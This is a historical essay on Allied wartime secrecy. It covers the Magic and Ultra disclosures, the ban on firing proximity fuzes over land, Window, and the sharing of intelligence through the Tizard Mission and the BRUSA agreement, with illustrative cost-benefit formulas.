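This would have been awkward because Marshall was also a witness. Clausen's report includes affidavits from Marshall, General MacArthur and General Gerow, who had run the army's war planning in 1941. Clausen travelled more than 55,000 miles in seven months and interviewed nearly a hundred people, some of them close to the fighting.

Carter Clarke, who had carried Marshall's letters and was in charge of the army and navy's most secret documents, also led a War Department investigation into the role of military intelligence. He knew the material better than almost anyone, but he was also responsible for keeping it secret. The public could not read his proceedings until Congress printed them after the war in *Pearl Harbor Attack*.

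### Congress makes Magic public

Japan's surrender in August 1945 removed the main military reason for hiding Magic. The joint committee of Congress began open hearings on 15 November. By the end of May 1946 it had heard 43 witnesses and taken about 15,000 pages of testimony, according to a history in the NSA's records.

On 7 December 1945, the fourth anniversary of the attack, the committee met in private before hearing more of Marshall's testimony. *Marshall questioned on Pearl Harbor final warning delay* (1945) says the members were reportedly discussing whether to cut parts of his letters to Dewey. Marshall had begged them to remove the references to German codes, *Time* reported, but the committee refused. Within days, a New Zealand newspaper quoted the letter in *Pearl Harbour Muddle* (Papers Past).

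Time complained that the committee had told the Germans for the first time that the Allies had broken their code. It also complained that the committee had betrayed the trust of the British, who had shared their secret on the understanding that the Americans would keep it. The German armed forces no longer existed by then, so the disclosure could not make the Allies lose a battle, but it might still have harmed British codebreaking against other countries.

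The hearings did not end the argument about Roosevelt, but both sides could now argue from the decrypts. Six Democrats and two Republicans signed the committee's majority report, and two other Republicans wrote a minority report. People who believed that Roosevelt had engineered the attack went on citing the minority report.

### The order to say nothing about Ultra

The British had meanwhile ordered everyone cleared for Ultra never to reveal, mention or hint at it, or to write or lecture about it. Group Captain F. W. Winterbotham issued the order, listed in The National Archives' *Instructions of 19 April 1945*, almost three weeks before Germany surrendered.

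Although Marshall's letter had revealed that the Allies were reading German codes, Ultra remained secret. The letter did not name Enigma or show how regularly the Allies had read it. Former German officers kept defending the machine. Some books mentioned Allied successes, but they mixed them with other sensational claims, and most readers ignored them. David Kahn's huge history of codebreaking, published in 1967, recorded no Western success against Enigma.

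The usual explanation for the silence is that Britain wanted to keep reading other countries' messages. Many governments still used rotor machines after the war, and they might have replaced them if they had known what Bletchley Park could do. Officials also worried that Germans would claim they had not been fairly beaten, as many had after 1918, when they blamed the defeat on traitors at home.

Both reasons had some force in 1945, but they grew weaker as cipher machines changed and the war receded. Historians and the public would benefit from releasing the secret, but they could not argue for disclosure because they did not know what officials were hiding. The officials who decided whether to release it had far more reason to worry about a harmful release than about a needless delay.

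Officials also tried to shape what people believed about the war. Aldrich (2004), in *Secrecy and British Intelligence since 1945*, finds that governments spent considerable resources on their own carefully packaged versions of the past, and that the policy on official history was itself secret.

### The disclosure of 1974 and the cost of the delay

The British government relaxed its ban somewhat in the spring of 1974, and Winterbotham, who had issued the order of 1945, published *The Ultra Secret*. That December a minister told Parliament that other veterans' obligations under the Official Secrets Act still applied (Hansard, 1974). Anyone who wanted to publish wartime experiences in intelligence was still supposed to consult the authorities first.

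Winterbotham's book, the first widely read account of Ultra, appeared before historians could check it against the decrypts, which helped claims such as his about Coventry to spread. A CIA reviewer called the book a "prolific source of misinformation" and mocked its explanation of American codebreaking against the Japanese navy. Historians could not study the decrypts at the Public Record Office until October 1977. Ralph Bennett, who had worked in Hut 3, was among the first to use them.

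Before 1974, historians wrote about campaigns without knowing what commanders had read about the enemy's plans. They might credit a general with a brilliant guess when he had been reading German orders, or blame bad luck when he had ignored them. Deutsch writes that the 1974 disclosure seemed to demand wholesale revision of the history of the war against Germany. He also finds it astonishing how little people had speculated about Allied codebreaking or pressed governments about it.

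Some historians may then have overcorrected. Burke argues that histories of American codebreaking in the Atlantic greatly overestimate its influence, and describes parts of the accepted story as unintended myth-making.

Secrecy also distorted the history of computing. During the war, Tommy Flowers and his team at a Post Office research station built a series of electronic computers for Bletchley Park. According to *Ultra revelations*, nobody described this work in any detail until a conference at Los Alamos in 1976. For three decades, historians left some of the earliest machines out of their accounts of the computer's origins, and Flowers could not claim credit for them.

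Missing files can also mislead historians about the documents they do have. Papers Past's *The secrets Whitehall will not reveal*, a newspaper article from the 1970s, gives the example of the Zinoviev letter, supposedly instructions from Moscow to British communists, which came to light in 1924. British intelligence had intercepted a stream of Soviet documents in those years. Unaware of this, historians thought the interception of such a letter so unusual that they looked for a special explanation, such as forgery. The other interceptions remove one reason for thinking the letter a fake, though they do not prove it genuine.

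## The ban on firing proximity fuzes over land

British officials could keep Ultra secret for decades after the war because the proof was in their own files. The proximity fuze was harder to hide because gunners had to fire it towards the enemy, and some shells would inevitably fail to explode. So for almost two years, the Combined Chiefs of Staff allowed its use only over water, where duds would sink. According to the wartime reports reprinted by the Naval Historical Center, the fuze was not to be used where there was "any chance" of the enemy recovering a dud.

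### Why American airmen wanted the ban

Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy* reports that some generals in the US Army Air Forces, including their chief, Henry "Hap" Arnold, advised against developing the fuze at all. They feared that the Germans would copy it and use it against Allied aircraft, or learn to jam it. Kevin Allen, writing for Warfare History Network, traces the Combined Chiefs' ban to these fears and says that the airmen were still insisting on the ban in 1944.

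Their worry was reasonable, because by then the Allies were sending hundreds of bombers at a time over Germany, often in tight daylight formations, and the Germans had few bombers to send back. So a better anti-aircraft shell would have helped German gunners more than Allied ones, at least over land.

If the Germans had discovered Ultra, they could have taken it away from the Allies, but they could not have used it against them. A captured fuze was more dangerous because they could do both. The rule for using a secret then needs another term, H, for the harm the enemy could do with his own copy:

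G > Δp × (V + H)

Ending the ban would have helped the army's ground forces most, but bomber crews would have suffered most if the Germans had copied the fuze. The army had asked for a million fuzes as early as September 1942, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that developed them. Only commanders responsible for both groups could weigh the benefit to ground forces against the risk to bomber crews.

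The Combined Chiefs could not ration the fuze on land as carefully as they rationed decrypts. Even late in the war, new fuzes worked properly only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Some of the failures burst early, but others came down whole. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one shell in a thousand left a fuze for the enemy to find. After 5,000 shells, the chance that he had at least one would be

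1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Artillery could fire that many in a day or two of heavy fighting, so a limited trial against German troops would have been almost as risky as general use.

### Performance at sea

The US Navy had first priority for the fuze, followed by the British navy, the US Army and the British army. This order suited the ban on firing it over land because it put the navies first. After the cruiser *Helena* first shot down an aircraft with the fuze in January 1943, ships in the Pacific kept using it, but the Americans waited about six months before introducing it in the Atlantic and Mediterranean. The fuze transmitted a radio signal, and the Germans were more likely than the Japanese to have listening stations on shore that could pick it up. The delay also gave the navy time to find faults in the fuze and teach gunners how to use it.

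The designers added a mechanism to explode a shell that had missed its target, partly so that the enemy could not recover it. The mechanism did not always work. In 1943, according to Allen, a dud fired by a ship landed on Sicily, and headquarters sent a special patrol to find it.

The fuze made naval guns much more effective. In 1943, a quarter of the anti-aircraft rounds fired by the navy's five-inch guns had proximity fuzes, and these rounds accounted for 51 per cent of the aircraft shot down. Dividing kills by rounds for each type gives the advantage of the new fuze over the time fuze:

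(51 / 25) ÷ (49 / 75) ≈ 3.1

Invention & Technology puts the advantage at six to one by the end of the war, after improvements to the fuze. One of the fuze's developers similarly estimated that it had destroyed 278 aircraft in the Pacific where time fuzes would have destroyed 46. A navy study cited by Allen gives about four to one, based on the number of shells needed for each aircraft. Some of this advantage may have come from better radar and fire control on the ships that received the fuze, but all three estimates suggest that it at least tripled the guns' effectiveness.

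### Defending London against flying bombs

In June 1944, the Germans began attacking London with V-1s, small pilotless aircraft that each carried about a ton of explosive. The V-1 flew straight, so it was an easier target than a bomber with a crew. The Allies lined up guns along the English coast, where they could fire shells with proximity fuzes over the Channel without much risk of losing a fuze to the enemy. At first, only American 90 mm and British 3.7-inch guns received these shells.

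According to Allen, the share of V-1s destroyed rose from 24 per cent to almost 80 per cent in about a month. *Shells hunt targets by radio* (Francis, 1945) gives a similar figure for the last week of the attacks, when the guns destroyed four out of every five V-1s they fired at. This was not four-fifths of all the V-1s launched, since fighters shot down some and others got past the guns.

The fuze was only part of the reason for the gunners' success. They also received new radar and an electronic predictor, which used the radar's data to calculate where to aim. They had a clearer field of fire on the coast and were getting more practice. The fuze still mattered a great deal, because even a well-aimed shell with a time fuze could burst too early or too late.

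The British had not told all their gunners about the fuze. Allen describes a Home Guard battery, used to firing thousands of rounds with little result, watching an American gun shoot down four V-1s with eight shells. When the British asked how, the American commander replied that his men came from Tennessee and were crack shots.

### The release in late 1944

After the Allies captured Antwerp in September, the Germans began firing V-1s at the port. The guns defending it could not fire out to sea as the guns in England did, so shells that failed to explode would fall on land, though mostly behind Allied lines. On 25 October the Combined Chiefs approved use of the fuze over land. Anti-aircraft guns on the approaches to Antwerp were the first to use it this way, and Allen credits them with shooting down more than 2,000 V-1s by the end of the war.

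Field artillery had to wait longer, because a howitzer shell that failed to explode would land among German troops, who could pick up the fuze and send it to the rear. Histories of the fuze usually give 25 December as the artillery's planned start date. But on 16 December the Germans attacked through the Ardennes, the hilly country of eastern Belgium and Luxembourg. Eisenhower formally asked for permission to use the fuze three days later, and by 21 December all restrictions were gone.

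| Date | Where the Allies could use the fuze |
|---|---|
| January 1943 | On American ships in the Pacific |
| Summer 1943 | On ships in the Atlantic and Mediterranean |
| Summer 1944 | Against V-1s, from guns on the English coast |
| 25 October 1944 | Over land in Europe, beginning with anti-aircraft guns |
| 21 December 1944 | Anywhere, including by field artillery |

If the planned date was Christmas Day, the German offensive brought the release forward by only four days. The Allies had been preparing for the release. According to Hugh Cole's official US Army history, whose last chapter is reproduced in Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, they had proximity fuzes for about 210,000 rounds on the Continent in December. Most were for anti-aircraft guns, but a few field artillery battalions had small stocks, and some had watched demonstrations.

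### Claims of earlier use

Allen's account begins on the first morning of the offensive, when German troops attacked a lightly armed American cavalry squadron at Monschau. Colonel Axelson, who commanded the artillery group supporting the squadron, decided that the emergency mattered more than the restrictions and did not wait for permission to use the new shells. His gunners fired them, they burst over the Germans' heads, and the attack collapsed.

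Cole found no evidence that two battalions in the US VIII Corps that had proximity fuzes fired any that day. Monschau was in another corps's sector, so his finding does not rule out Axelson's story. Cole also says that a very few battalions in the First Army had already fired the new ammunition, but he does not make clear whether they did so in combat or in practice.

Ross, a veteran army engineer, believed he had seen the fuze several weeks before that. In *Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge*, he describes watching a tank destroyer with a 90 mm gun fire at German pillboxes near Simmerath, a few miles from Monschau. Every shell seemed to burst about thirty feet above the ground. When Ross asked the gunner how he set his fuzes so accurately, the gunner said that a magnet in the nose made the shells explode at the right height.

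The uniform bursts are good evidence for a proximity fuze, since thirty feet was about the height the Americans wanted for ordinary artillery. A gunner without official information might well have guessed that the fuze used a magnet. Ross suggests the vehicle had come from Antwerp with some of the anti-aircraft ammunition, but he was writing from memory and had no record of the shells. Citizendium's *Proximity fuze* claims more broadly that land artillery used the fuze in the South Pacific in 1944, but does not name a unit or battle.

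If Axelson or the crew at Simmerath did fire the fuze early, they exposed every bomber crew over Germany to a risk that the Combined Chiefs had spent two years avoiding. Axelson at least had a large and immediate gain from doing so, whereas the gunner at Simmerath was only shelling pillboxes at the bottom of a slope.

### How much did the fuze matter in the Ardennes?

The fuze's main advantage against ground troops was that it burst shells above them without anyone having to calculate the height. A shell that explodes on impact throws many of its fragments upwards, so men in a trench or lying flat may survive. A time fuze could produce an air burst, but observers usually had to watch the first rounds and correct the setting. With the proximity fuze, gunners could get air bursts at night or in fog, when the Germans expected to be fairly safe.

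General George Patton, commander of the US Third Army, wrote that on the night of 25 to 26 December his men had used the fuze near Echternach and "actually killed 700" Germans. Francis reports that 60 howitzer shells killed 702 men crossing a river in rubber boats. He doesn't name the place or the commander, but Echternach is on the river Sauer and the totals are almost the same, so the two accounts probably describe the same incident.

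Patton's claim is hard to check. Sixty shells killing 702 men would mean almost twelve deaths per shell, which is high even for men crowded into boats, and neither account explains who counted the bodies in the dark. According to Cole, German records on the causes of casualties in this period do not exist, and American ones are woefully inadequate.

Francis describes the crossing as a sneak attack, but Cole records that the Americans were driving this wing of the German army back to the Sauer on Christmas Day and the day after. The men in the boats may therefore have been trying to escape.

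Allen describes another success at Malmedy, where American gunners fired proximity-fuzed shells to support the town's defenders. Some of the attackers ran straight into the artillery fire, shouting that they surrendered. He also cites estimates that the fuze had killed as many as 2,000 Germans by 23 December, a week into the fighting and only two days after the official release, but he gives no basis for them.

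Patton later claimed that "the funny fuze won the Battle of the Bulge for us". Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, thought it might have saved Liège. Cole calls such claims "grossly exaggerated". He says the artillery used the fuze only a few times before the Allied counterattack in early January, usually at night or in bad weather. He bases this on a 1950 study by Royce Thompson, who, according to the U.S. Army's *The Ardennes*, worked for years on material for the official history.

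Cole's account is the most reliable on this point because he had access to Thompson's detailed research, while Patton and Bush were recalling a weapon they admired. He does not show that the fuze was weak, since gunners could have killed many Germans at Malmedy and Echternach without changing the course of the offensive. Cole judged that the Germans had lost the initiative by the evening of 26 December, so the killing near Echternach came too late to stop their advance.

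Some popular accounts also exaggerate how many proximity-fuzed shells the Americans fired. The forum discussion *Could proximity fuses have halted the bomber offensive against Germany in 1944?* repeats the claim that they fired 200,000 in the Ardennes. That claim may have confused shells fired with shells prepared, since Cole says the Americans had prepared 210,000, mostly for anti-aircraft guns.

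### Captured fuzes and jamming

According to Francis, the Germans overran an ammunition dump holding thousands of shells with the new fuze but did not realise what they had captured. The Americans sent cooks, waiters and truck drivers into a counterattack and recovered the dump intact.

Francis was writing for a popular magazine soon after the fuze became public, and he names neither the dump nor the unit that recovered it. He also places the fighting in early December, before the offensive began. If the story is broadly true, the ban left a serious gap, because the army could still store thousands of fuzes where the Germans might capture them.

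German troops realised soon after the artillery began firing that the Americans had something new. Prisoners complained about the air bursts, and some said that such a weapon should be outlawed. According to an American intelligence report cited by Allen, German commanders offered a reward for an intact fuze. Invention & Technology reports that the Germans gathered fragments but could not piece them together before the war ended.

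Shells bursting at an even height in fog would also have shown German engineers that a proximity fuze could work, though not how to build the parts or make them by the million. Francis says the engineers had given up on a fuze of their own, but according to the wartime reports they were still working on one when the fighting stopped. The bursts would have been informative in either case.

The Germans could also have tried to jam the fuze, as Winfield Salisbury had done in his tests for the Americans. They would first have had to learn how it worked and what frequencies it used, but with an intact fuze to study, they could probably have built a jammer much sooner than a copy. By the end of the war the Americans had some less vulnerable models, though even these were too easy to jam, according to a navy report.

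The possibility of jamming also weakened the airmen's case for the ban. If the Germans had copied the fuze, Allied bombers could have carried transmitters to set off the shells before they came close to the aircraft. Jamming might not have worked against every shell, but the easier it was, the less useful a German copy would have been.

### Was the fuze held back too long?

By the end of 1944, the Allies had far more fuzes than a year earlier, and the Germans had far less time to copy them. American factories had made only 126,000 for the army by December 1943, and a model small and simple enough for field howitzers had gone into production only that September. The army had few fuzes to fire before 1944, so the ban on land use made little difference to it. In 1944 the factories made 8.3 million fuzes for all the services, and by the end of the year they were making more than 40,000 a day.

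To copy the fuze, Germany would have needed large-scale manufacturing as well as an understanding of the design. In the last months of the war, five American plants assembled some 70,000 fuzes a day, using parts from more than 2,000 suppliers. One company alone delivered over 400,000 miniature radio valves a day. German factories were under heavy bombing and short of materials.

If the enemy needs L months to produce a copy and the war will last another T months, he can use the copy for only T − L months. With h as the harm he can do each month,

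H = h × (T − L)

or zero if the war ends before the copy is ready. Suppose, with invented figures, that German gunners with a copied fuze would have shot down 100 more bombers a month, and that the Germans would have needed six months to start using it.

| Release for use against German troops | Months until Germany surrendered | Months with a German copy | Extra bombers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 1944 | 11 | 5 | 500 |
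| 25 October 1944 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 21 December 1944 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The table probably overstates the danger in June, because making a few fuzes in six months is much easier than supplying thousands of guns. The Americans needed more than two years to go from 500 fuzes a day to 40,000. But in the summer of 1944, the Combined Chiefs could not know when the war would end, and they had to consider that German gunners might soon be firing at even larger bomber formations.

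The ban was therefore easier to defend in June than in October. It deprived American and British soldiers of the fuze's help in the second half of 1944, as they fought from Normandy to the German border. Nobody can reliably estimate how much difference that help would have made, especially since the fighting in the Ardennes is such a poor guide to what the fuze could do. An October release for howitzers might have saved many lives at little risk to bombers, but only if the army had also shipped enough of the right shells. In mid-December its field artillery in the Ardennes still had very few of them.

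The Combined Chiefs' policy was better than Arnold's original advice not to develop the fuze. Following that advice would have protected American bombers from a German copy, but the Americans would have lost its benefit at sea, where the fuze was most useful and the Germans had little chance of recovering it.

### Window

The British had a similar dispute over Window, strips of metal foil that bomber crews dropped to confuse enemy radar. A strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects its signal strongly. The German Würzburg radar, which directed guns and night fighters, used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so strips about 27 centimetres long worked against it. A cloud of them filled the operator's screen with false echoes.

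British scientists had shown by 1942 that Window worked, but those responsible for air defence feared that the Germans would copy it and blind British radar in the next attack on London. Unlike the proximity fuze, Window would be easy to copy, because the Germans would find the strips on the ground the next morning and any factory that could cut foil could make more. In the rule's terms, Δp was close to one and L was close to zero, so the decision to use Window depended on which side would gain more once both were using it.

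The Germans already knew the principle behind Window. They had tested their own version, called Düppel, and Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had restricted work on it for fear that the British would learn of it. Both sides were therefore protecting an idea that the other already had. The real risk for the British in using Window was that the Germans would no longer have a reason to hold back Düppel.

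By the summer of 1943, this risk had become much smaller because the Germans had few bombers left to send against Britain. On the night of 24 July, the RAF used Window for the first time, in a raid on Hamburg, and lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 per cent. In its attacks on the Ruhr between March and July, it had lost about 870 bombers in some 18,500 flights, or 4.7 per cent. At that rate it would have lost 37 over Hamburg. The raid was one of a series that killed more than 30,000 people in the city.

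If the British had used Window from March, the Germans would have adapted sooner, so it would have saved fewer than two-thirds of the bombers lost over the Ruhr. After Hamburg the Germans sent fighters to look for bombers by the light of fires and searchlights, and later brought in a radar with a longer wavelength that the existing strips did not affect. But even if Window had prevented only a quarter of the Ruhr losses, it would have saved about 220 bombers, most with a crew of seven. The Germans began using Düppel in late 1943, but their bomber force was too weak to gain much from it. The last few months of the British delay therefore probably did more harm than good. The case for waiting was stronger in 1942, when the Germans could still have mounted larger raids and the RAF had fewer bombers to protect.

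Göring's caution also made some sense, because by 1943 Germany was suffering far more from bombing than Britain. But by restricting research on Düppel, he discouraged work on defences against it, and his radar operators had no good way to counter the foil that British bombers dropped over Hamburg.

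## Sharing secrets among allies, from the Tizard Mission to BRUSA

Göring's restrictions kept a useful invention from his own engineers. Britain's problem in the summer of 1940 was that its scientists had invented more than its factories could produce. The United States had the factories, but it was neutral, and the British doubted that it could keep a secret.

When a country shares a secret, more people can leak it, but the ally may be able to do more with it. Let V₁ be what the secret is worth to the country if it tells nobody, and p₁ the chance that the enemy discovers it. Let V₂ be what it is worth once the ally has it too, including anything the ally gives in return, and p₂ the new chance of discovery. If discovery would make the secret worthless, the country should share it when

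(1 − p₂) × V₂ > (1 − p₁) × V₁

If, to use invented numbers, sharing raises the chance of discovery from 5 to 20 per cent, the ally has to make the secret only about 19 per cent more valuable for sharing to be worthwhile. American factories could easily add that much to the value of a new radar device by mass-producing it. The United States could add much less to the value of Ultra in 1940, when it was not fighting Germany and Bletchley Park was still learning to exploit Enigma. Britain therefore had good reason to share its radar before its codebreaking.

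### The Tizard Mission

The scientist Sir Henry Tizard suggested early in 1940 that Britain share its radar with the Americans so it could use their factories. According to Bournemouth University's *The Tizzard Mission*, Churchill and the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt opposed the idea. Churchill changed his mind after the fall of France, on condition that he heard beforehand which secrets the mission would disclose.

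Attempts to trade one secret for another had already failed. *The First Americans* (Sherman, 2016) describes how the US Army and Navy repeatedly refused to share the Norden bombsight, which was designed for accurate bombing from high altitude. A British offer of ASDIC, equipment for detecting submarines, also produced no agreement. In July 1940 Lord Lothian, the British ambassador, proposed to President Roosevelt that Britain explain any device that interested the Americans, without asking for a promise in return. Britain did not want a "bargain of any description", though it hoped that the Americans would reciprocate and let it use their radio industry.

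This was sensible, because a buyer cannot judge what a secret is worth until he has seen it, and then he no longer needs to pay. But it was also risky, because a law passed that June let the Americans sell Britain military equipment only if the heads of their army and navy certified that the United States did not need it.

Tizard reached Washington in August. Six colleagues followed in September with an early cavity magnetron, a device that generated powerful radio waves of very short wavelength. In airborne radars that used longer waves, the echo from the ground drowned out the echo from any aircraft beyond a certain range. The magnetron largely solved this problem and was small enough to fit in an aircraft.

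The British showed the cavity magnetron at a Washington hotel to Alfred Loomis, a wealthy amateur physicist who later helped investigate whether an enemy could jam the proximity fuze. Sherman dates the meeting to 11 September, but WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015) dates it to the 19th. Loomis soon placed large orders with American manufacturers, and by mid-October he had arranged for a new radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He told his cousin Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that the Americans could now start "two years ahead of where we were".

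The mission also brought details of Frank Whittle's jet engine and a paper on the feasibility of an atomic bomb. Fandom's *Tizard Mission*, a wiki article, adds a design for the proximity fuze. John Holdren, a White House science adviser quoted in Imperial College London's *The Tizard Mission*, includes the fuze among the technologies the exchange led to. That probably overstates the British contribution, since the Americans solved the hardest problems themselves. But Britain gave up very little by sharing research it could not turn into a working shell.

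Both sides still held something back. Roosevelt apologised that Britain could not have the Norden bombsight unless it could show the Germans had something similar. The British did not tell the Americans about Enigma. In July Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had told Roosevelt's envoy William Donovan that he was confident of anticipating the German air force's moves, but not why.

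The British had hesitated to disclose the magnetron because they feared the design would reach German intelligence, according to Brittain (1985), in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*. The Germans did get a magnetron in February 1943, but it came from a British bomber they had shot down near Rotterdam.

### The codebreakers' visit of 1941

Tizard's openness made an exchange of codebreaking secrets easier to propose. General Joseph Mauborgne, commander of the US Army's Signal Corps, was so impressed by Tizard's talk on radar that he invited Tizard to see an American set. Two days after the talk, on 31 August, General George Strong, an army observer in London, suggested that the two countries exchange their work on German, Italian and Japanese ciphers. Strong apparently had no authority to do so, but Mauborgne supported him.

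The US Navy's first answer was "an emphatic 'No'". The army's intelligence chief understood that the navy feared helping the British break American codes. Stimson overcame this resistance, and the NSA dates the news of Roosevelt's approval to 24 October.

When Strong made his offer, the Americans had very little to trade, because they did not break Purple until late September. The British had more to lose. Alastair Denniston, who ran Bletchley Park, wrote in November that its progress on German and Italian ciphers was so vital that "we cannot agree at once to hand it over unreservedly". British codebreakers also saw Herbert Yardley's 1931 book as evidence that the Americans were careless with secrets.

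In February 1941 two army and two navy officers brought a replica of the Purple machine to Bletchley. Their hosts had orders not to discuss Enigma. John Tiltman, who was looking after the visitors, thought this would ruin any future cooperation, and that the visitors were bound to notice they could not enter about a quarter of the office. He persuaded Menzies to change the policy. Gilbert writes that Churchill had already agreed in January to share information about Enigma without delay. But Churchill did not approve the disclosure at Bletchley until 27 February, so either the January decision was less definite than Gilbert suggests or it had not reached the codebreakers.

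Churchill's approval covered Bletchley's machines and methods, but not the decrypts. Menzies also insisted that the visitors list in writing everyone they would tell. The visitors hesitated because they were too junior to commit their services, but signed after Tiltman left them alone for an hour and a half. Lieutenant Robert Weeks, the senior naval officer, promised to tell only Laurance Safford, the head of the US Navy's codebreaking unit, and only by word of mouth. The army officers could tell three people. These written terms allowed only eight Americans to know the secret, including the four visitors.

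These tight limits caused friction among the Americans. Their naval attaché in London demanded to know what Weeks and his naval colleague were doing in Britain, and hinted at a court martial when they refused to tell him. After the visitors returned in April, some navy officers thought they had given away a Purple machine for nothing. The visitors could not tell most of these critics that Leo Rosen had studied the bombe closely, or that Weeks had brought home a sketch of Enigma's wiring.

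But secrecy does not fully explain the complaints, because Safford was allowed to hear about Enigma and was still the loudest critic. Other Americans were disappointed that the British had not handed over an Enigma machine. According to Sherman, Bletchley had none to spare. The two army officers were more positive, and reported that the material they received would save a large staff several years of work.

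### The naval agreement of October 1942

The balance between the two countries changed in 1942. The Americans were now at war and losing ships off their own coast, and Bletchley could no longer read the Atlantic U-boats' messages. When Tiltman visited Washington in April, he learned that the US Navy wanted to attack the U-boat cipher itself. In May Menzies agreed to help, with Churchill's approval.

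Britain could not build machines for the four-rotor Enigma quickly enough, and by September the US Navy had decided to build its own. The Americans already understood the principle of the bombe. If the British had refused to cooperate, the Americans might have run a separate operation under their own security rules.

In October 1942 Edward Travis, who had taken over from Denniston at Bletchley, and Captain Carl Holden, the US Navy's director of communications, agreed to collaborate fully against the U-boat cipher. The two sides would exchange intercepted messages and solutions, and the British would give technical help. The Americans took the lead on Japanese naval codes.

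American industry could now mass-produce machines for breaking Enigma, as it had mass-produced the magnetron. The US Navy eventually built more than a hundred four-rotor bombes. Gilbert credits them with solving 2,940 German naval keys between June 1943 and April 1945, and another 1,600 for the German army and air force. V₂ was now far above V₁, which had not been true in 1940.

Once Britain shared the decrypts, it no longer controlled how the Allies used them. When Admiral Pound objected to attacks on refuelling U-boats in April 1943, he could argue with Admiral King but could not overrule him.

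### The BRUSA agreement

The US Army still had no such arrangement. Its troops began fighting the Germans in North Africa in late 1942, and it wanted its own ability to break Enigma. The British thought American security was lax and feared it would expose Ultra. The *Chicago Tribune*'s Midway story that summer is unlikely to have reassured them.

British forces made mistakes too. In March 1943, they sank a tanker and two merchant ships bound for Tunisia without first arranging enough sightings to explain the attack. A decrypt of 14 March showed that the German air force blamed the losses on a breach of security. According to Gilbert, Churchill wanted to stop supplying decrypts unless commanders saved them for "great occasions" or disguised their source properly.

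Two months later the British and the US Army reached an agreement, now known as BRUSA. Defense Media Network's *When Telford Taylor and U.S. Army G-2 Gained Access to Ultra* traces it partly to a meeting at Bletchley between its staff and a three-man American team. Travis signed for the British on 17 May 1943. Strong, who had made the unauthorised offer of 1940 and now headed army intelligence, signed for the Americans. His superiors approved the agreement on 15 June. The text, in a War Department (1943) file, covers the ciphers of the Axis armies, air forces and secret services but leaves diplomatic messages for later negotiation.

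| | US Army | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Japanese army and air force ciphers | German and Italian army and air force ciphers |
| Methods | Shared everything it knew about finding and solving these ciphers | Did the same |
| Results | Liaison officers at Bletchley could see every decrypt and choose what to send home | Liaison officers had the same right to American decrypts |
| Work on Enigma | Could solve some keys in Britain and research new methods in Washington | Ran the main operation and helped train the Americans |
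| Field commands | Attached an American officer wherever the commander was American | Provided the units that delivered Ultra |
| Security | Accepted the British rules | Could change the rules only with American consent |

Bletchley's director also had the final say on which messages went to commanders in the field. The Americans received almost everything they had asked for, but they had to accept British control over how Ultra reached their own generals.

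According to the agreement, the two countries did not each set up a full operation against Enigma because duplicating the work would have taken a great many people and created an "unavoidable extra risk to the security of the source". For similar reasons, Americans who solved Enigma keys in Britain could transfer elsewhere only in very urgent cases. More than 200 Americans eventually worked at Bletchley, compared with the four who had visited in 1941.

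A leak anywhere, the agreement warned, would endanger the source in every theatre of war. This is why the British wanted common rules. An American commander might consider only what Ultra was worth to American forces. If that was a share s of its total value, he would act when

G > Δp × s × V

In the earlier example of the tanker without a cover story, the gain was 8 units, the added chance of discovery was 10 per cent and the total value was 200. If s is one third, the commander counts an expected loss of only 6.7 units and attacks, although the alliance's expected loss is 20. British commanders faced the same temptation. Common rules, enforced by officers who did not answer to the local commander, made it harder for either side to risk the other's share.

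Each country also promised to warn the other immediately if it learned that an enemy had broken the other's ciphers. They would then try to agree on a response, because a sudden change of cipher might show the enemy how the Allies had found out.

BRUSA did not end the rivalry. In his covering memo in the War Department file, Strong argued that the agreement would meet the army's immediate needs and give it "the experience required for achieving independence in this field". The British were slow to share everything they had promised. Gilbert reports that it was September before Churchill persuaded Menzies to send Washington all British signals intelligence without restriction.

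### Allies outside the agreement

According to USCIB, the British and Americans had an understanding from 1941 that neither would pass decrypts to a third country without the other's consent.

Until June 1940 the British gave France decrypts of the German air force's main Enigma key. When France fell, French officers who knew the secret were within the Germans' reach. Gustave Bertrand, who had handled the exchange for the French, assured the British that his people would stay silent. They apparently did, but the British had no way of making sure.

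By the end of the war, French troops under American command had spent about six months protesting against Sixth Army Group's estimates of German strength, which rested partly on Ultra decrypts they could not see. The American commander of the air force that supported the army group wanted a joint headquarters in which French officers filled many of the posts, so the Americans banned Ultra from the building. The three senior officers there who knew about Ultra went to the army group every morning for a briefing. If an urgent message arrived later in the day, an American Ultra officer walked over to tell them.

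This officer spent at least half his time as an assistant intelligence chief at the air headquarters, where the deputy chief was a Frenchman who was not supposed to know about Ultra. He reported that the Americans always kept complete control and that the French "sat around as non-working deputies". He thought there were enough Frenchmen at the headquarters to keep Ultra out, but too few to make it a real partnership.

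USCIB's reviewers concluded that the French were not particularly handicapped, because Americans who could read Ultra guided their operations. This may be true of the fighting, but it is an American judgement. The French had good reason to resent estimates that nobody would explain to them.

In China the Americans tried training an ally without revealing what they already knew. The Chinese wanted decrypts, and the senior American in the joint intelligence organisation there lobbied Washington to provide them, but the authorities refused. Instead the US Navy set up a separate radio unit with about a hundred Americans and as many Chinese. Other American units gave it no technical help, so the Chinese could learn little from it about American successes elsewhere. The unit solved some simple Japanese codes used on the rivers, though its commander thought most of the results had little intelligence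 value.

### Warnings to the Soviet Union

In the spring of 1941, decrypts showed German forces moving east. On 3 April Churchill sent Stalin a short warning about German armoured divisions moving towards Poland, and attributed it to a "trusted agent". Stalin suspected that Britain was trying to draw him into the war. The USCIB review also says that the British and Americans had agreed to warn Moscow of the coming invasion on the basis of Japanese diplomatic messages, but it relies on its writer's memory and cites no document.

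Churchill disguised his source, so he did not give Stalin the best reason to believe him, which was that the information came from the Germans' own messages. But Stalin also dismissed similar warnings from Soviet agents, so he might not have believed a decrypt either.

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Britain kept sending the Soviets intelligence with its source disguised. Revealing the real source would have been dangerous, because Bletchley knew from decrypts that the Germans were reading some Soviet ciphers. If a Soviet headquarters had mentioned Enigma in one of those ciphers, the Germans could have learned that Britain was reading it.

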